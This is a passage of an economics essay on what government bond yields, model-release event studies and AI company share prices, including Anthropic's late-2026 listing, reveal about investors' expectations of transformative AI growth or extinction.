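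Borrowing can also raise rates without any change in how much people want to save. In August, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that real yields in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Halperin also thinks that borrowing for data centres is probably pushing rates up. Companies borrow for data centres because they expect AI to earn money, but they can expect that without expecting AI to transform the economy.

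Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes high long-term yields to government deficits instead. AI shares fell sharply in the week of the US midterm elections, which was also the week of METR's report, and he attributes the fall to fears of stricter rules for data centres. If AI spending had been holding up long-term yields, he argues, they should have fallen too. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall, but the yield that investors expected on a ten-year bond bought ten years later did not. This evidence covers only one week, and it bears more on data centres than on a transition. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports a third explanation, from an analysis by the economist Tom Lawler. According to three models, much of the year's rise in yields came from higher expected short-term rates.

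Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% would raise rates so much that deficits and data centres would hardly matter. That is true if investors are confident of a boom. If they see only a 5% chance of one, that chance raises a ten-year yield by about half a percentage point, and nobody can separate that rise from the effects of a war, a large deficit and a central bank fighting inflation.

### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

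Studying many AI events together should average out unrelated news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) did this for US bond yields, and a July 2026 extension covered 30 release dates of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If good news about AI raises expected growth, yields should have risen.

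Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to divide the releases into two groups. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group. In the main test, chance alone would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time over a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 4% of the time over 30 days. A different test, which makes weaker assumptions about release dates, gives 3% and 12%. Leaving out two or three particular releases can make the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. The effect is probably real, but less certain than the strongest of these results suggests.

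It is much less clear why yields fell. In the simplest model, investors either became less hopeful about growth or thought that extinction or extreme abundance had become less likely. If lower growth expectations were the whole explanation, each release would have reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It would be strange for investors to become that much gloomier about growth each time AI turned out better than expected. A lower perceived risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone wouldn't affect the ratio of their prices, but the ratio moved.

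Other explanations for lower yields are compatible with faster growth. AI may enrich wealthy people, who save much of what they gain, leaving more money to lend. Faster growth may also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, so lenders accept a lower yield. The cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases, which counts against the second explanation.

In an October 2025 article, Andrews and Farboodi took their results to mean that investors doubted AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. The more cautious July 2026 version concludes only that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously, and that the data can't show which effects they expect.

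Bad news about AI companies can lower yields too. On 15 October, the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two high inflation reports. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about AI and growth. So we can't tell from a fall in yields alone whether investors have become more or less impressed by AI.

### Who would gain, and who could bet on it?

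The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average person, but the gains from AI might go to only a few people. Suppose the people who hold most government bonds expect AI to take their jobs and reduce their consumption by 3% a year. With the same ρ and γ as before, they would accept a real interest rate of −2%, even if the economy as a whole grew by 30%.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that builds this idea into a full model. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. There, people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives because wealth will determine how much AI labour they each control, and interest rates rise before the transition.

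Chow and colleagues answered the objection about inequality in their original post. They argued that rich investors have more influence on interest rates because they have more money, so what those investors expect for themselves matters most. They also thought that growth of 30% would have to benefit almost everyone. The second point is weaker, since an economy could grow very fast while people who depend on wages got poorer. Maresca's two papers show that a reasonable change in assumptions can reverse the direction rates move, so low rates are weaker evidence against a transition than Chow and colleagues suggested in 2023.

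Another objection is that few traders could profit from being right about extinction. A trader who expects real rates to rise can borrow a 30-year inflation-linked bond, sell it and buy it back later at a lower price. If the yield rose from 3.2% to 6%, a bond that pays everything at the end would lose more than half its value. But the trader profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money, so a catastrophe that surprised everyone else would earn the trader nothing.

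The reply is that rates also depend on savers, who would have reason to spend more if they expected to die soon, whether or not they could profit from a bet. Someone who expected a boom could collect their winnings from betting on it, though the money would matter less once they were rich. This makes bond yields better evidence about booms than about extinction, because ordinary savers may never have considered the risk of extinction, and the few traders who have can't easily profit from it.

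Investors may also be wrong, as Chow and colleagues accepted from the start. They estimated that, if so, those who recognized the mistake could make at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone, which gives large funds a good reason to study the question. But the funds may have no better information than anyone else. They can't see METR's redacted evidence either, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

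An episode in February 2026 shows how unsettled investors' views are. The research firm Citrini published an essay written as if from June 2028, in which companies replace software engineers, analysts and managers with AI, and consumer spending collapses. Share prices fell soon afterwards, allegedly because of the essay. Halperin doubted its economics, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever AI produces, but he took the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look. If the essay did cause the fall, another explanation is that many investors may not have thought the possibility through before. The essay was a story about the future and contained no news, so investors who had already considered that possibility carefully would have had little reason to sell.

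### What Anthropic's shares can tell us

Chow and colleagues preferred bonds to shares for several reasons. Extinction would make shares worthless, so hope and fear push their prices in opposite directions. Governments might take over the most powerful AI companies, or the companies might have promised to share their profits. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. If profits grow at the same rate as the economy forever, a share's price is

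price / yearly profit = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, shares cost about 33 times yearly profit when growth is 2%, but only about 3 times when growth is 30%. With γ at 1, growth doesn't change the ratio of price to profit. Economists disagree about γ, and one estimate the paper cites would put it at 10. Average share prices could therefore fall because investors had become certain of a boom, although shares in a company that captured much of the new profit could still rise. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in Nvidia's shares.

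The paper's other reason was that the company that develops transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange. That problem has shrunk since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They rose 17.1% on the first day, according to RTTNews' *Treasuries Skyrocket Amid Sell-Off On Wall Street* (2026), and fell 8.5% on the second, according to Asianet Newsable, leaving them about 7% above the offer price. Buyers already knew of METR's report and Anthropic's warning about acceleration. Their enthusiasm shows that they expected Anthropic to make a lot of money, but not how suddenly they expected AI to improve.

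A high share price for an AI company could reflect either steady growth or a small chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose investors pay 30 times yearly revenue. If revenue doubles every year for three years, it will be eight times as large. Investors who want a return of 15% a year would then need the company to be worth 5.7 times its revenue, or 19 times its profit if it keeps 30 cents of each dollar. Plenty of ordinary companies cost that much. Doubling every year is steady exponential growth, and much slower than Anthropic's recent growth. The same price would also make sense to someone who thought the company had a 5% chance of becoming worth 600 times its revenue today and would otherwise fail.

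Watching shares and bonds together is more useful. If investors became more confident of a boom, the simple theory predicts that real yields and the shares of leading AI companies would both rise. If they became more afraid of extinction, yields would rise and shares would fall. In the week to 20 November, both fell. The ten-year yield on ordinary government bonds dropped by 0.2 percentage points, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, had its worst week since March 2020. An analyst quoted by RTTNews attributed the mood to worries about high valuations, profitability and whether companies could keep up their investment. Nvidia's own troubles, including the departure of Jensen Huang, added to the fall. So two weeks after METR's report, investors seemed to be worrying more about whether the spending would pay off. These worries did not set a lasting trend in bonds, and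 by 2 December the ten-year yield was back at about 5.06%, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026).

### Software companies

Software shares can fall sharply without investors expecting a sudden transition, even though software companies are among the most exposed to the future in Citrini's essay. Suppose a software company's profit grows by 5% a year and investors want a 10% return. They should pay about 20 times its yearly profit. If they come to expect competition from AI products to stop that growth, they should pay only 10 times. They should also pay about 10 times if they still expect 5% growth but now see a 5% chance each year that AI will wipe the company out.

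The company has lost half its value in both cases. Even if fear of a transition explained the entire fall, a 5% yearly risk means an average wait of 20 years. Investors who were certain that AI would make the company worthless in two years would pay less than twice its yearly profit. A price of ten times profit is therefore far too high for investors who expect the gap to close soon.
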